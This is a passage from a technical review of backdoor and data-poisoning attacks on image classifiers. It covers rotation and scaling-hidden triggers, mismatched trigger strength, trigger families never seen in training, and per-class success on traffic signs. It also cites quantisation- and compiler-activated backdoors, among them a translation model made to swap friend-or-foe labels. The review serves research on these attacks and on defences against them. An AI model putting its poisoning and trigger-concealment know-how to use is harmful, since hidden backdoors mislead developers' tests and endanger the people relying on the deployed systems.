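Wu and colleagues also tested whether random rotation during training would remove the backdoor. Rotating every training picture by up to 45 degrees in either direction cut the ASR for a 45-degree trigger from 80.68% to 0.81%. But for a 30-degree trigger, the backdoor partly moved to other angles. The model trained without random rotation assigned at least half of the signs turned by 25 to 45 degrees to the target class, while the model trained with it did so for signs turned by 65 to 80 degrees.

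The overlap in angle between clean and poisoned signs explains most of this shift. After random rotation, clean signs appear at angles from −45 to 45 degrees, and signs poisoned at 30 degrees appear from −15 to 75. Most signs in the overlap have correct labels. Only poisoned signs appear between 45 and 75 degrees, so the model learns to associate those angles with the target class. A developer who tested only the original 30-degree trigger would conclude that the backdoor was gone.

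*BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) also used rotation as a trigger, along with sideways and vertical shifts. It started from the earlier finding that users can disable many ordinary backdoors by rotating or shifting pictures before classification. If the model has learned a particular rotation as its trigger, this defence could activate the backdoor.

In most of these attacks, the attacker rotates the object or the picture, and the deployment software does nothing unusual. But software could cause the same rotation by accident. Phones often store photographs sideways, with a tag that records how to turn them upright. If the training code reads the tag and the deployment software ignores it, many pictures will be rotated 90 degrees when they reach the deployed model. Wu and colleagues show that a model can learn that rotation as a trigger, but they did not test this kind of mismatch.

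### Could a different resizer activate a backdoor?

None of the studies covered here activates a backdoor by switching resizers between training and deployment, though such an experiment may exist elsewhere. Quiring and Rieck studied concealment attacks, but they resized training and test pictures in the same way, so their results don't show whether such a switch can activate a backdoor.

Experiments with blur make it plausible that a change in preprocessing alone could activate a backdoor. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained models to assign blurred pictures to a target class, and the models did so 100% of the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Models without the backdoor chose that class for 9.84%, 10.08% and 2.33% of pictures. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Resizers also differ in how much they blur, so a model might learn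 to recognise one of them. Duan and colleagues' results suggest that a model can distinguish quite similar kinds of damage, such as those from JPEG and JPEG 2000.

The difference between two resizers can be much fainter than deliberate blur. An attacker who only supplies data also has the problem that the training resizer processes every poisoned file and may remove the traces the model is supposed to learn.

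A trigger-and-change version could use a picture that looks different after each resizer processes it. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) shows that one file can turn into two completely different pictures at two output sizes. The eight-pixel row in the previous section turns black in Pillow but not in OpenCV. If a model already had a backdoor triggered by black squares, a file prepared this way could activate it in a product that uses Pillow but not in a training pipeline that uses OpenCV.

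This follows from the arithmetic of resizing, but none of these studies measured its attack success rate (ASR). The mismatch would also matter only for that file. The model itself would have an ordinary backdoor, which a developer would find in either pipeline by testing the model with a visible black square.

Wu and colleagues considered using an object's size as a physical trigger but chose rotation instead. From a moving car, a sign's apparent size changes from frame to frame, while its angle stays roughly the same. This makes size less practical as a trigger in the street, but whether a change of resizing software could activate a backdoor is a separate question.

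### Attacks that change the code or the model

Other attacks also make the system that runs differ from the one the developer tested, but they don't depend on how the deployed system preprocesses pictures. Rance and colleagues put their backdoor into augmentation code, the software that randomly alters training pictures for variety. When the malicious code blurs or rotates a picture, it also changes the label to the target class. The original dataset can be clean, but the attacker has to get the developer to run the code.

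Quantisation, which here means storing a model's weights with fewer bits, can activate a backdoor in the model. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) trained translation models to confuse friendly and hostile forces. They then calculated how far each weight could move and still round to the same stored value, and retrained the models on correct translations while keeping the weights within those limits. The team measured no such confusion in the retrained models at full precision. Quantisation rounded the weights to the same values as the malicious model's, and the models then reversed up to 85.02% of friend-or-foe identifications.

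Compilers, which convert a model into faster code for particular hardware, can have a similar effect. They often reorder calculations, which causes tiny rounding differences. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) designed models that amplify those differences when a trigger is present. The trigger succeeded no more often than chance before compilation, but 100% of the time after compilation with ordinary, unmodified compilers. Using identical image preprocessing in testing and deployment would not prevent either the quantisation attack or the compiler attack, because quantisation and compilation change the model's calculations rather than its input.

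## What happens when the trigger looks different at deployment?

A trigger can change between training and deployment even if nobody planned a mismatch. Suppose a classifier trains on square photographs shrunk straight to 224 by 224 pixels, and some of the shrunken images contain a 20-pixel patch centred 34 pixels from the right and bottom edges. The deployed product instead shrinks photographs to 256 by 256 and keeps the central 224 by 224. The patch survives the crop, but it is about 23 pixels wide and sits about 11 pixels further right and down. JPEG compression can also soften its edges, and different normalisation constants can lower its contrast. A camera can change the trigger's size, position and contrast all at once.

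Researchers study changes to the trigger in two ways. Some alter only the trigger, for example by moving it a few pixels to the left. This isolates one property of the trigger, but no real pipeline does it. Others apply an ordinary operation such as flipping or compression to the whole picture, which is closer to deployment but often changes several properties at once. The results seem to conflict, since moving a trigger by three pixels can disable one backdoor, while another responds to triggers that the model never saw in training.

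### Moving the trigger by a few pixels

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3 by 3 black-and-grey square in the bottom right corner of the poisoned images. At test time, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% with the square in that corner, but fell below 50% when they moved it two or three pixels. Making the grey pixels darker than their training value of 128 also lowered the ASR sharply, but making them brighter had no effect.

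The team then either flipped each whole test picture left to right, or shrank it by a few pixels with bilinear resizing and filled the gap with black borders of random width. The table gives the ASR in per cent, with ranges covering the two networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34.

| Trigger | Unchanged | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid square | 100 | 0.8–1.1 | 14.9–22.7 | 1.5–1.6 |
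| Faint square | 100 | 0.8–0.9 | 18.2–40.8 | 1.8 |
| Symmetrical pattern, clean-label | 95.6–98.7 | 95.7–98.8 | 24.2–67.1 | 3.7–4.8 |

Flipping did not change the symmetrical pattern because it looks the same in a mirror. Position probably explains much of the damage from shrinking too. If every placement of the shrunken picture is equally likely, the square stays exactly in its corner 1 time in 9 (11%) after a two-pixel shrink and 1 time in 25 (4%) after a four-pixel shrink. These chances are roughly in line with the solid square's ASRs. But shrinking also blurs a square this small, so the test can't fully separate the effects of position and blurring.

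Operations that left the trigger in place had little effect on ASR. On the ResNet-34, heavy random noise cut clean accuracy from 94.1% to 36.4%, but the solid square still had an ASR of 100%. Under random changes to hue, contrast, brightness and saturation, all three triggers kept an ASR of at least 92.6%.

The backdoor may be less sensitive to the trigger's position in a realistic poisoning attack. Li and colleagues randomly cropped the pictures before pasting the square on, so the square stayed in the same place throughout training. An attacker who supplies finished files can't do this, because the developer's random crops would shift the trigger along with the picture. The model would then probably learn to tolerate small shifts.

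### Training on a trigger that moves

Li and colleagues tested this idea by randomly flipping the poisoned pictures and shrinking them by up to four pixels before training. The solid square then had an ASR of 100% in every test in the table above, and the faint square never fell below 98.7%. After a four-pixel shrink, the symmetrical pattern reached 90.9% on VGG-19 and 98.7% on ResNet-34. Its ASR on unchanged pictures fell from 95.6% to 86.0% on VGG-19, which the team attributes to a shortage of poisoned images. That attack poisoned only a quarter of the target class, and a varying trigger takes more examples to learn.

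The black borders could also have become a trigger, so the team applied the same random transformations to the clean training pictures. An attacker who only supplies data can't change the clean pictures, so in a real attack the model might learn the borders as well as the square.

The tolerance also had limits. When the test pictures shrank by more than the four pixels used in training, the ASR dropped steeply.

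The team also printed pictures with the trigger and photographed them from near and far. In every example shown, the model trained on transformed triggers predicted the target class, "deer", while the ordinary backdoored model predicted the correct class. There are only a handful of examples and no reported success rate, but they agree with the digital tests. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) assumes that a backdoor built for realistic use will tolerate compression and resizing. The 2020 results suggest that an attacker may have to train for that tolerance.

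### Fainter and stronger triggers

In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (USENIX Security 2025), Lin, Zhao and colleagues tested triggers whose strength differed between training and deployment. They trained a separate model for each trigger strength and tested every model on every strength. The experiments covered seven attacks in thirteen variants on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA, mostly with a ResNet-18. The poisoning rate was 10% for CelebA and 5% for the other datasets.

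For a square patch, the team varied the opacity. At opacity 0.3, each pixel is 30% patch and 70% picture, so a white patch on a background of brightness 100 appears as about 147. This is part of the CIFAR-10 grid, with the ASR in per cent:

| Opacity in training | Test: 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.29 | 16.88 | 21.55 | 23.86 | 25.89 |
| 0.3 | 88.95 | 98.72 | 99.98 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
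| 0.5 | 42.71 | 92.35 | 99.88 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 1.0 | 9.90 | 10.25 | 46.49 | 97.01 | 99.98 |

These figures appear to count the target class's own pictures, so an ASR near 10% means that the trigger did nothing.

A model trained on patches at opacity 0.3 responded to every stronger patch, which Lin and colleagues call generalisation. A model trained on solid patches ignored faint ones, which they call overfitting. This is probably because a model trained on faint patches has to react to a small signal, and a stronger patch gives it more of the same signal. A model trained only on solid patches does not need to become that sensitive. The team found some support for this inside the networks, where stronger test triggers pushed the neurons most involved in the backdoor further from their normal activity.

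The grid also helps predict what happens when an attacker guesses the wrong resizer. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the wrong resizer made the intended black square much paler, matching a black patch at opacity 0.25 for fixed-width bilinear resizing and 0.06 for area averaging. A model trained on solid patches didn't respond even at 0.3, so a hidden test trigger should fail under either resizer.

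The effect on training is harder to predict, because an opacity of 0.25 falls between 0.2, where the backdoor barely formed, and 0.3, where it formed fully. A poisoned file made for the wrong resizer might still plant a backdoor that a solid square could activate later. This is an inference from experiments with a different patch, and none of these studies tested it.

One of the thirteen variants used JPEG compression of the whole picture as its trigger, so the team tested it by changing a real preprocessing setting. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on light compression (quality 80) had an ASR of 84.50% at quality 80 and 91.69% at quality 20. A model trained on very heavy compression (quality 10) had an ASR of 93.08% at quality 10 but only 15.93% at quality 80.

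The pattern was similar across most of the eight networks the team compared at a 10% poisoning rate. After training on solid patches, the ResNet-18 had an ASR of 11.78% at opacity 0.3, while SimpleViT, a transformer, had 92.59%. Two other transformers scored 11.03% and 13.74%, so the fainter patch doesn't work this well on all transformers. Lin and colleagues attribute SimpleViT's result to its much larger size.

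A small physical test used stickers of different sizes and translucent pink plastic sheets on models trained with digital triggers. Stickers larger than the training trigger and sheets more opaque than it could activate the backdoor, while smaller stickers and fainter sheets failed. The attack success rate was generally lower than in the digital tests.

### A larger trigger is not always a stronger one

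The same rule holds only sometimes for trigger size. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on a cartoon patch 10 pixels wide had an attack success rate (ASR) of 27.92% when the patch shrank to 5 pixels. A model trained on the patch at 5 pixels had an ASR of 99.93% when it was enlarged to 10 pixels.

On CelebA's larger pictures, enlarging a patch could break the backdoor. A flower patch that was 8 pixels wide in training had an ASR of 99.84% at that width, 37.23% at 12 pixels and about 29% at 16, the usual rate for failed triggers on this dataset. Lin and colleagues explain that a small patch and its enlarged copy may overlap very little, so the copy has different colours where the model learned to detect the original. A white ring failed in the same way. A flower with a fan shape was less affected by enlargement, but it also failed at the largest widths.

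These experiments enlarged only the patch. When a product switches to a larger output size, the objects in the picture grow along with the patch, and the grid doesn't cover that case.

### Why a mixture can beat an exact match

Using the same trigger in training and deployment doesn't help if it is too faint for the model to learn. At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, a model trained with trigger patches only at opacity 0.1 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 11.64% when tested at that opacity, so the backdoor never formed.

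Lin and colleagues then kept the poisoning rate at 10% but gave half the poisoned images a patch at 0.1 opacity and the other half a more opaque one. They tested each model at ten opacities from 0.1 to 1.0 and recorded the lowest and average ASR.

| Opacities in training | Worst ASR | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| One opacity, best results from 0.4 to 1.0 | 10.61% | 84.67% |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 89.29% | 98.76% |
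| 0.7 and 0.1 | 92.77% | 99.08% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 66.98% | 92.83% |

The two figures in the first row come from different models. Training at 0.2 alone gave a slightly better worst case, 16.16%, but that hardly changes the comparison. The abstract by Lin and colleagues attributes the 92.77% to the mixture of 1.0 and 0.1, but the paper's table and detailed heatmap both list 66.98% for that mixture and 92.77% for the mixture of 0.7 and 0.1.

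The worst case was always the test at opacity 0.1, and half of the poisoned pictures had exactly that opacity, so the gain doesn't come from mismatch alone. The model failed to learn the trigger from faint examples alone, but learned it when half of them were replaced with clearer ones. It probably learns the trigger's pattern from the clear patches and learns to respond to a weak version of it from the faint ones.

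Training on a mix of patch sizes also helped. When half of the training patches were 3 pixels wide and half were 10, the attack success rate was at least 80.92% at every test width from 2 to 10. Training on 10-pixel patches alone gave a rate of 10.57% at a test width of 2.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the heatmaps contain two very different results for what appears to be the same set-up, a 3-pixel patch at a 10% poisoning rate. When the two models were tested at 10 pixels, one had an ASR of 91.70% and the other 17.75%. Differences between individual mixtures may therefore be partly due to chance, but the gap between 10.61% and the worst case is large for all seven mixtures the team lists.

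### Triggers that never appeared in training

In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) activated a backdoor with patterns that were absent from the training data. The attacker poisons the data with a single trigger, the anchor, and later uses a family of related triggers. The attacker doesn't know the victim model's architecture or training process, so they design the anchor and the family on a substitute model trained on separate data.

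A classifier first converts a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then uses that list to compute a score for each class. Successful poisoning moves pictures with the anchor into a compact region of representations where the target class has the highest score. A trigger that looks different should still work if it moves pictures into the same region.

Feng and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let γ be the target class's lead over the next class at the centre of the anchor's region. Let L be the most that any score can change when the representation moves by one unit, and let ρ be the distance from that centre within which nearly all pictures with the new trigger fall. The new trigger works on those pictures if

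2Lρ < γ

The condition includes a factor of 2 because the target's score can fall by Lρ while a rival's rises by the same amount. If the lead is 6 and L is 1, the new trigger has to keep pictures within 3 units of the centre. The condition doesn't measure how similar the triggers look.

The team tested the attack on five datasets and five architectures at three poisoning rates. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was 99.5% for the anchor and averaged 97.1% across the family. With 0.5% poisoned, the family's average was at least 90.0% in all 25 combinations of dataset and architecture. Clean accuracy fell by up to 3.4 points with 0.5% poisoned and by up to 5.3 points with 5% poisoned.

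A further experiment varied how the attacker chose the new triggers. The optimised family had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.1%. Random variations within the same limited set of directions around the anchor averaged 75.0%, and discarding those whose representations strayed too far raised this to 93.5%. Variations in other directions had an ASR of 10.1%, about the rate expected from an ineffective trigger with ten classes. The backdoor therefore responded to a range of patterns, but not to arbitrary ones.

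The mathematics is less conclusive than the experiments because it assumes that the anchor's region forms in the victim model and that this model doesn't differ too much from the substitute. The team also doesn't estimate L across the whole model, so an attacker can't use the formula to guarantee success against a real model. Patterns designed on one model can sometimes fool another without any poisoning. The paper's main tables don't separate that effect from the backdoor, because they don't show how often a clean model chooses the target class for the same triggers.

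*Lilith* is also weak evidence about accidental mismatches, because the attacker selects triggers that should reach the right region, while the changes a resizer or camera makes to a trigger don't depend on the model.

### When a mismatch weakens a backdoor and when it doesn't

Most of the apparent conflict arises because these studies changed different aspects of the trigger. In the 2020 experiments, the square always appeared in the same corner, so the model learned to rely on its position as well as its pattern. The backdoor was therefore sensitive to moving the square but tolerated brightening it, which changed neither.

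A mismatch can strengthen a backdoor if it adds more of what the model has learned to detect. Lin and colleagues tested a trigger made of faint stripes across the whole picture. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on stripes of strength 10 had an ASR of 66.28% when tested at that strength and 96.51% at strength 20.

Tests with ordinary image operations support the same conclusion. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) applied JPEG compression, slight blur, colour shifts and random geometric changes to test pictures. The attack success rate (ASR) of pasted patches fell. Stripes still worked after most of the operations, but not after compression. The paper attributes its own attack's resilience to using a prominent natural feature as the trigger, such as the background colour of a portrait.

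In object detection, *BadDet+* (2026) found that JPEG compression at test time reduced the ASR only modestly, even at settings that damaged ordinary detection. Feng and colleagues report that their triggers also kept a high ASR after flipping, noise, JPEG compression, resizing and partial covering, but they show this in a plot and don't state the rates in the text.

The studies with the most detailed figures on opacity, size and unseen triggers mostly changed the trigger directly. None of them reports what happens when a developer replaces one library's resizer with another's. The closest test is in the 2020 study, which shrank the picture but also moved it and added borders.

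A large solid patch would probably still work if deployment used a different resizer, but a trigger made of fine detail would be much more likely to fail. A different crop or output size is riskier for the attacker, even with a solid patch, unless the patch varied in position and size during training.

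## Why does the attack succeed more on some classes and datasets?

A backdoor's ASR can depend on a picture's original class, the target class and the dataset, and a single average hides most of this variation. Quiring and Rieck, for example, averaged their results over ten target classes, and the 6.96-point spread in the later VGG19 experiment combines differences between target classes, resizing libraries and algorithms.

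A high average attack success rate (ASR) can include a class on which the attack usually fails. In an invented example, a road-sign classifier has ten classes, and the attacker wants it to label every sign with a yellow patch "speed limit". The tester has 100 triggered pictures from each of the other nine classes. The trigger works on 99 of 100 pictures in eight of those classes, but on only 20 of 100 in the ninth, whose signs are yellow. The ASR over all 900 pictures is 90.2%. If the test set has only ten yellow signs and the trigger works on two of them, the ASR rises to 98.0%, although the trigger still fails on 80% of the yellow signs.

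### Hidden triggers on traffic signs

The most detailed per-class results for a trigger hidden by resizing come from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), working with Radboud University. Reif (2024) first described the experiments in *The Image Scaling Attack and Unveiling its Risks in Traffic Sign Classification*. Reif, Stolz and colleagues give the same figures in *The Image Scaling Attack*, so the two papers count as one study.

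The team used the German traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, which has 43 classes and more than 50,000 pictures. They kept two sizes of each training picture and added rotated, sheared, cropped and recoloured copies, for a total of 108,828. They enlarged them all to 800 by 800 pixels, and the training code then shrank them to 64 by 64 with Pillow's nearest-neighbour method, which reads only 0.64% of the pixels at this scaling ratio of 12.5. The hidden trigger can survive only if the attacker alters the files after the cropping and rotation, which an outside data supplier may not be able to do.

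The team resized the 12,630 test images directly from their original sizes to 64 by 64. Training and test preprocessing therefore differed slightly, but the team did not vary this difference or measure its effect. It can't have harmed ordinary classification much, because the clean model's accuracy was 97.14%.

#### A yellow patch with changed labels

The first attack hid a yellow rectangle or ellipse in pictures of any class and changed their labels to "100 km/h". The shape, shade, size and position varied at random. With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.03% and clean accuracy was 97.08%. With 70% poisoned, the ASR was 99.92% and clean accuracy was still 92.32%.

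Reif and colleagues added the trigger to every test picture, including the 3.56% that already belonged to the target class, "100 km/h". Including those pictures barely changes an attack success rate of 99%. The clean model classified 3.31% of the same triggered pictures as "100 km/h", so the yellow patch did not make it more likely to choose that class.

The wrong labels would have been easy to find. "100 km/h" signs made up only 3.30% of the training data. After the attacker relabelled 5% of all pictures, about 59% of the pictures labelled "100 km/h" would have shown some other sign.

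#### A green patch with correct labels

The clean-label attack hid a green rectangle, always in the same place, in some of the "100 km/h" pictures. The results depended strongly on how many of them the attacker altered:

| Poisoned share of the target class | Share of all training pictures | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17% | 22.85% | 96.47% |
| 10% | 0.33% | 79.26% | 96.50% |
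| 30% | 0.99% | 93.46% | 95.66% |
| 50% | 1.65% | 99.81% | 97.03% |
| 70% | 2.31% | 99.86% | 96.55% |

The target class's own pictures matter more for the weakest result. Without them, 22.85% would be about 20%.

The clean-label attack needed a smaller share of the whole dataset than the 5% used in the dirty-label attack. This doesn't mean that clean-label poisoning is more efficient, because the team did not test the dirty-label attack below 5%, and the dirty-label trigger varied while the green clean-label trigger stayed fixed.

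#### Swapping two whole classes

The third attack altered the whole image, so that every priority-road sign (class 12) became a give-way sign (class 13) when scaled down, and vice versa. The labels still matched the full-size images. The model then classified 98.41% of ordinary priority-road signs as give-way signs, and 99.58% of ordinary give-way signs as priority-road signs.

This attack has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the sense used here. The model fails on both classes all the time, and clean accuracy fell to 84.94%, so any developer who tested the model on ordinary pictures would notice. The attacker also has to replace every training picture in both classes, because the model can't reliably learn the swap if some pictures keep their true labels.

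#### Stickers on real signs

In the physical test, an object detector found the sign in a photograph, and the backdoored classifier received the cropped sign. A yellow sticker made the dirty-label model classify the sign as "100 km/h", while pink and green stickers had no effect. Reif and colleagues report that the yellow sticker worked reliably across lighting conditions, angles and distances, but they don't give the number of attempts or a success rate for each type of sign.

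The green sticker also worked on the clean-label model, but only when its shade and position were close to those used in training. This agrees with the earlier experiments on moving triggers, because the yellow patch varied during training and the green sticker did not.

The team also hid two other kinds of trigger at a poisoning rate of 10%. Slightly warping the whole picture gave an ASR of 96.09%, and blending a second picture over the first gave 99.81%.

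### Why yellow signs resisted a yellow trigger

In the dirty-label experiment with 5% poisoning, the model predicted the target class slightly less often for priority-road signs than for the other source classes. Priority-road signs are yellow, and Reif and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes failed to distinguish the patch from the sign.

The evidence for this is a heatmap, with no separate ASR for the class, but the other results limit how low that ASR could be. The accuracy figures from the swapping experiment imply that priority-road and give-way signs together made up about 11% of the test pictures. If half of those were priority-road signs, and every failed attack in the test set involved one, the trigger would have failed on about one priority-road sign in six. The true share was probably smaller, because some failures must have involved other signs. An overall ASR of 99.03%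 is still compatible with a noticeable weakness on one class.

A green patch should avoid the problem if colour is the cause. The clean-label model, which was trained with a green patch, assigned triggered pictures of every class to the target with high confidence when half of the target class was poisoned. But that experiment also changed the labels, the poisoning rate and the way the patch varied, so it doesn't isolate the effect of colour. Repeating the dirty-label attack with a green patch would be a better test.

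### What the dataset changes

#### Resolution

Whether images need downscaling depends on their original resolution. Networks for 32-pixel datasets such as CIFAR-10 often take images at their original size, so there is no downscaling step to exploit. Quiring and Rieck therefore had to enlarge their CIFAR-10 images, and the DLR team enlarged its traffic signs too.

Enlarging the pictures lets the researchers choose a favourable scaling ratio. Hiding a full change of 255 brightness levels shifts the average brightness of the surrounding area by only about 1.6 levels at a ratio of 12.5, but by about 64 levels at a ratio of 2. A dataset of large photographs might allow the higher ratio, but a real dataset of small cropped signs would not, unless the attacker supplied unusually large files.

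The scaling ratio mainly affects how well the attacker can hide the trigger from people, because the model receives only the downscaled image. High attack success rates on enlarged datasets are therefore good evidence that a model can learn the trigger, but weak evidence that the attack would be practical on the original files.

#### Number of classes and pictures per class

The size of the target class limits the poisoning rate of a clean-label attack. In a dirty-label attack, it determines how conspicuous the wrong labels are. If there are K equally large classes and the attacker relabels a share ρ of the dataset, the share of wrong labels in the target class is about

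ρ ÷ (ρ + 1/K)

The table applies this formula to a poisoning rate of 1%.

| Number of equal classes | Highest possible clean-label poisoning rate | Wrong labels in the target class at 1% dirty-label poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 43 | 2.3% | 30% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 91% |

A poisoning rate that is inconspicuous on CIFAR-10 can be unrealistically high on ImageNet. But having many classes doesn't by itself prevent a strong backdoor. OmClic had an attack success rate of 100% on datasets with 10 and with 60 classes.

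#### Backgrounds

The background affects how easily people notice the hidden trigger and how well the model learns it. To hide a black square in a pale sky, the attacker has to scatter very dark pixels over a smooth, bright area, where they stand out. On a nearly black background, the changes are small and hard to see, but the square is also hard for the model to detect after the image is shrunk. A busy, bright background such as sunlit leaves suits the attacker better, because the dark pixels are hard to notice among the leaves and the square still contrasts with them in the shrunken image.

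Enlarged pictures probably don't represent real photographs well in this respect. Enlarging adds pixels but no fine detail, so the altered pixels sit among smooth neighbours. The DLR team didn't compare backgrounds or test whether people noticed the changes. Reif adds the condition that the picture must not be displayed too large.

### Why the direction of the trigger matters

The problem with yellow on yellow is one case of a more general pattern, which is that a trigger works best when it changes a picture in a way that ordinary pictures rarely vary. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for ordinary backdoors.

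They treat a picture, or a network's internal representation of it, as a point in a space with many dimensions. The trigger moves the point by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, and the attacker labels the result as the target class. In a simple case with two classes, and for a trigger that is long enough, the model's expected loss on triggered inputs is at most

r/ρ + C · (h/ρ)^α

Here r is the model's expected loss on data poisoned in the same way as its training set, ρ is the poisoning rate, and C and α depend on how the loss is measured. The term h describes the overlap between ordinary and triggered data. It is the chance that an ordinary input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction, for the class where that chance is higher.

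If ordinary inputs vary widely in that direction, h is large, and similar-looking inputs will have conflicting labels. If they hardly vary, h is close to zero and the triggered inputs form a separate group. A longer trigger also lowers h. The bound falls as the poisoning rate rises, but heavy poisoning can damage performance on clean inputs.

Wang, Xian and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian data, the best direction for a trigger is the one with the lowest variance. The trigger's squared length then has to grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of training examples. If ordinary data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction works once there is enough data. This helps explain how some triggers can succeed even though people can't see them.

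#### A test with two dimensions

A test of the theory used artificial data with two classes side by side, with a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. A trigger of length 3 therefore moves a point 1.7 standard deviations horizontally or 4.2 vertically. With 100 training points, 20% of them poisoned, the error on triggered points was lowest when the trigger was vertical, and longer triggers worked better.

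The vertical direction had the lowest variance, but it was also at right angles to the line between the classes, so this test can't fully separate the effects of the two. A horizontal trigger moves some points towards the other class, which could cause errors unrelated to variance.

#### A test with dark patches

The team also varied the brightness of a small patch in the bottom right corner of MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures, with 5% of the data poisoned. These are the ASRs:

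| Patch brightness (0 to 255) | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 72% | 91% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51% | 62% | 80% | 87% | 99% |

The MNIST row fits the theory well. The corners of MNIST images are almost always black and so vary little, which makes a change of three levels enough for an ASR of 91%. With a change of one level, ordinary and triggered images are nearly identical, and clean accuracy also dropped to 82%.

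The CIFAR-10 row doesn't clearly show that larger changes work better, unless the team added the brightness to the original pixels instead of replacing them as they describe. A patch that replaces the pixels is almost black at brightness 1, and on a bright photograph that is a larger change than a patch of brightness 30.

The theory is consistent with the result for the yellow sign, but it doesn't predict how large the effect should be. It assumes that the trigger moves every picture by the same amount, which a patch covering part of a sign does not do. It also assumes that the trigger is the same in training and deployment, so it doesn't cover a resizer that changes the trigger's direction or reduces its magnitude.

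### How the choice of target class matters

Some pairs of source and target class are easier to learn than others. The best evidence comes from attacks with several target classes, in which the same trigger makes the model classify, for example, cats as trucks and ships as birds. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied these attacks in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, using ordinary visible triggers and no preprocessing mismatch.

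Adding targets made the attack harder. On CIFAR-10 with 0.2% of the data poisoned, the ASR was 87.8% for one target, 50.7% for five and 43.8% for ten. With 5% poisoned, the ASR was 97.4% for one target and 86.7% for ten, a much smaller gap.

If the attack has only one target class, the model just has to detect the trigger, but if it has several, the model also has to recognise what the picture originally showed. If it mistakes a cat for a dog, it may output the target assigned to dogs, and the attack fails. Assigning cats and dogs the same target keeps this mistake from affecting the attack.

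To choose the targets, Wang, Tian and colleagues trained a substitute model and averaged its internal representations of the pictures in each class, which gave every class a position. They grouped classes with nearby positions and assigned each group a target class, choosing the assignment with the largest total distance between source classes and their targets.

The baseline for this method was random assignment, except on CIFAR-10 with ten targets, where the baseline assigned each class to the next one in the list. The table gives the gain in attack success rate (ASR) over the baseline, averaged across a range of poisoning rates.

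| Dataset | Few targets | About half the classes | Every class a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2 points (2 targets) | 9.2 points (5) | 5.8 points (10) |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.8 points (10) | 17.5 points (50) | 5.7 points (100) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 22.0 points (20) | 14.0 points (100) | 6.4 points (200) |

The last column shows the effect of target choice alone. Every class there is its own group, so grouping can't help, and the gain of about six points must come from pairing each class with a more distant target. Much of the larger gain in the other columns probably comes from grouping, because with 100 or 200 classes, a random grouping rarely puts similar classes together.

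The Tiny-ImageNet figures exclude the lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%, at which neither method worked. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and 100,000 training images, so at that rate there are only 2.5 poisoned images per source class on average, compared with 25 for CIFAR-10.

The extended version of *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) also compared 200 random assignments with two targets on CIFAR-10. The correlation between ASR and a standard measure of how well the classes were grouped was 0.514. Grouping quality therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in ASR, so it is a useful but limited guide for an attacker.

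The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's network to choose the targets. With five targets on CIFAR-10, replacing the substitute model's architecture or training method changed the ASR by at most 3.3 points. Similar networks apparently arrange the classes in similar ways. But these experiments compare whole assignments, so they don't show which class would be the best target in an ordinary one-target attack.

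### Signals that are already in the data

Some classes may be easy targets even before anyone poisons the data. If a pattern appears mostly in pictures of one class, a model can learn to associate that pattern with the class. An attacker can then add the pattern to other pictures to try to make the model assign them to that class.

*Statistical Adversaries* (Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski, 2026) searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels and used statistical controls to remove chance associations. Adding the remaining patterns to images changed models' predictions in the expected direction, and the effect carried over to different architectures. The effect was also more specific to the intended class than that of general image damage. The paper concludes that some of these weaknesses come from the dataset rather than from the quirks of one model.

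Earlier work is consistent with this. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) built triggers for three ordinary networks and found that the triggers also worked on other networks trained on the same data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives the example of ImageNet's "tennis ball" class, which an attacker can make a model predict by slightly changing a test picture, without touching the training data.

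*Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* describes a way to find everyday objects that already appear alongside other classes in datasets such as ImageNet. These objects can also become backdoor triggers, because an attacker can relabel the pictures that contain one and use it as a physical trigger without editing the images.

Natural signals are another reason to compare a backdoored model with a clean one. The clean model's rate can differ between target classes, so a tester has to measure it separately for each. A pattern that only makes a class more likely is weaker than a backdoor that makes that class the model's first choice for nearly every picture.

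### Which classes would a preprocessing mismatch affect most?

None of these studies compared classes while changing the resizer between training and deployment. The DLR team's explanation for the yellow signs comes from tests of a concealment attack. The explanations based on trigger direction and target choice come from studies of ordinary backdoors, and the work on natural signals mostly used unpoisoned models.

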